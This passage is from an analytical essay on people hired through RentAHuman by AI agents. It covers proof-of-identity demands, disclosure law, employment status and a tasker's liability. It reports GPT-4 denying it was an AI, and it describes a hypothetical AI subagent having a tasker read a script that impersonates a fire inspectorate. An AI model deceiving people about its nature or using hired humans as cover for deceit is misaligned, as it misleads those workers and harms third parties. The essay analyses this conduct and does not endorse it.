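Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Bank staff had to explain software's loan refusals, which they could not change or properly explain. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. A longer field study, which SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) summarises, found that the duty to explain such decisions could turn into pressure to accept them. These workers had colleagues and a continuing job. None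 of the 16 interviewees was a tasker hired by an AI agent, and taskers may have even less chance to object.

### What hirers owe taskers

Posters on RentAHuman often want to know a lot about the people they hire. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 job listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, collected on 31 May 2026. Two people coded each listing for 13 requirements, and a third settled disagreements. About 31% of listings required proof of identity, and 24% involved using or verifying a personal account. On a 0-to-5 scale of how much a job required people to reveal or do, 56% of listings scored 4 or 5.

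The study also compared 72 listings that the platforms labelled as coming from an AI agent or bot with 676 labelled as human. The other 31 had unclear labels.

| Requirement | All listings | Labelled agent or bot | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photo | 37.1% | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated checks | 19.4% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% |

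These differences are weak evidence about AI agents. The 72 listings came from only 20 account names, and the labels do not show who wrote a task. Removing the listings under one name reversed the difference for repeated checks. The overall figures are more reliable, though they measure what posters requested rather than what taskers handed over. In some listings, the photo or account was the job itself rather than proof that it was done.

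A tasker who supplies an identity document and a photo taken at the scene is also easy for the police to find, but the poster may have given only a display name. Platforms would be fairer if they verified posters at least as carefully as posters verify taskers.

The law gives taskers some right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule should cover an AI agent that exchanges messages with a tasker, but it is less clear that it covers a listing an agent posts through a programming interface. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a sale or purchase. Hiring a tasker could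 count as a purchase of services, but the law requires an intention to mislead. If an AI agent decides by itself to deny being one, as GPT-4 did in 2023, its user may have had no such intention.

Neither law requires the client to reveal the purpose of a job. Requiring full disclosure would go too far, since a shop that hires someone to test its service has a good reason to keep the purpose secret. A platform could instead require the client to give a verified name and a truthful general category for the job, such as market research. The warehouse tasker would then have seen a company's name beside a script that mentioned the fire inspectorate.

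Rights to pay and injury cover depend partly on whether the tasker is an employee. JURIST argues that the more exactly software specifies a task, the stronger the case that the tasker is an employee. Courts have disagreed even about Uber drivers. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were workers entitled to the minimum wage, but in January 2026 an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. Compulsory workplace insurance usually covers employees but not independent contractors, so a tasker who falls while photographing a building may have to pay the medical bills.

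European Union countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt new rules on platform work. Under these rules, people are presumed to be employees if the facts show that a platform controls and directs them, unless the platform proves otherwise. The rules do not cover sites that only display job advertisements. RentAHuman does more than that because it also holds the payment, but an AI agent or its user, rather than RentAHuman, may direct the work.

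A contractor still has a right to the agreed pay but may have no one to claim it from. A JURIST commentary warns that a platform's terms may disclaim responsibility for what AI agents post, and an AI agent cannot be sued. Even a tasker who can identify the client would rarely find $25 worth going to court over. Some people cannot take paid tasks at all. When the Iranian attorney who wrote the commentary tried to register, RentAHuman said its paid tasks were not available in Iran.

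### The warehouse tasker

On the original facts, the tasker believed the script and is probably not guilty of any crime that requires knowledge or an intention to deceive. The rival could not win a claim for deceit either, because an honest belief is a defence even if it is unreasonable. A negligence claim would be a little stronger, because an inspectorate does not normally pay strangers $25 to make its calls and the tasker could have phoned the inspectorate to check. But courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, and the tasker probably owed the rival no duty of care.

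The result would change if the subagent had told the tasker that the inspectorate was a cover story. The tasker would then know the essential facts, and believing it was legal to impersonate an official would not excuse them. If the tasker had posed as the police for the same client the day before, that would also be strong evidence that they knew.

Suppose instead that the tasker asked whether the inspectorate was really the client, and the subagent replied, "Please just read the script." Going ahead would be careless, but it would be wilful blindness only if the tasker thought the story was very probably false and deliberately avoided finding out. If the tasker no longer cared whether the story was true, that could be enough for a civil claim in deceit.

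The tasker could also become liable by improvising. If the warehouse manager asked for an inspector's badge number and the tasker made one up, that lie would be the tasker's own, even if the tasker still believed the inspectorate had ordered the call.
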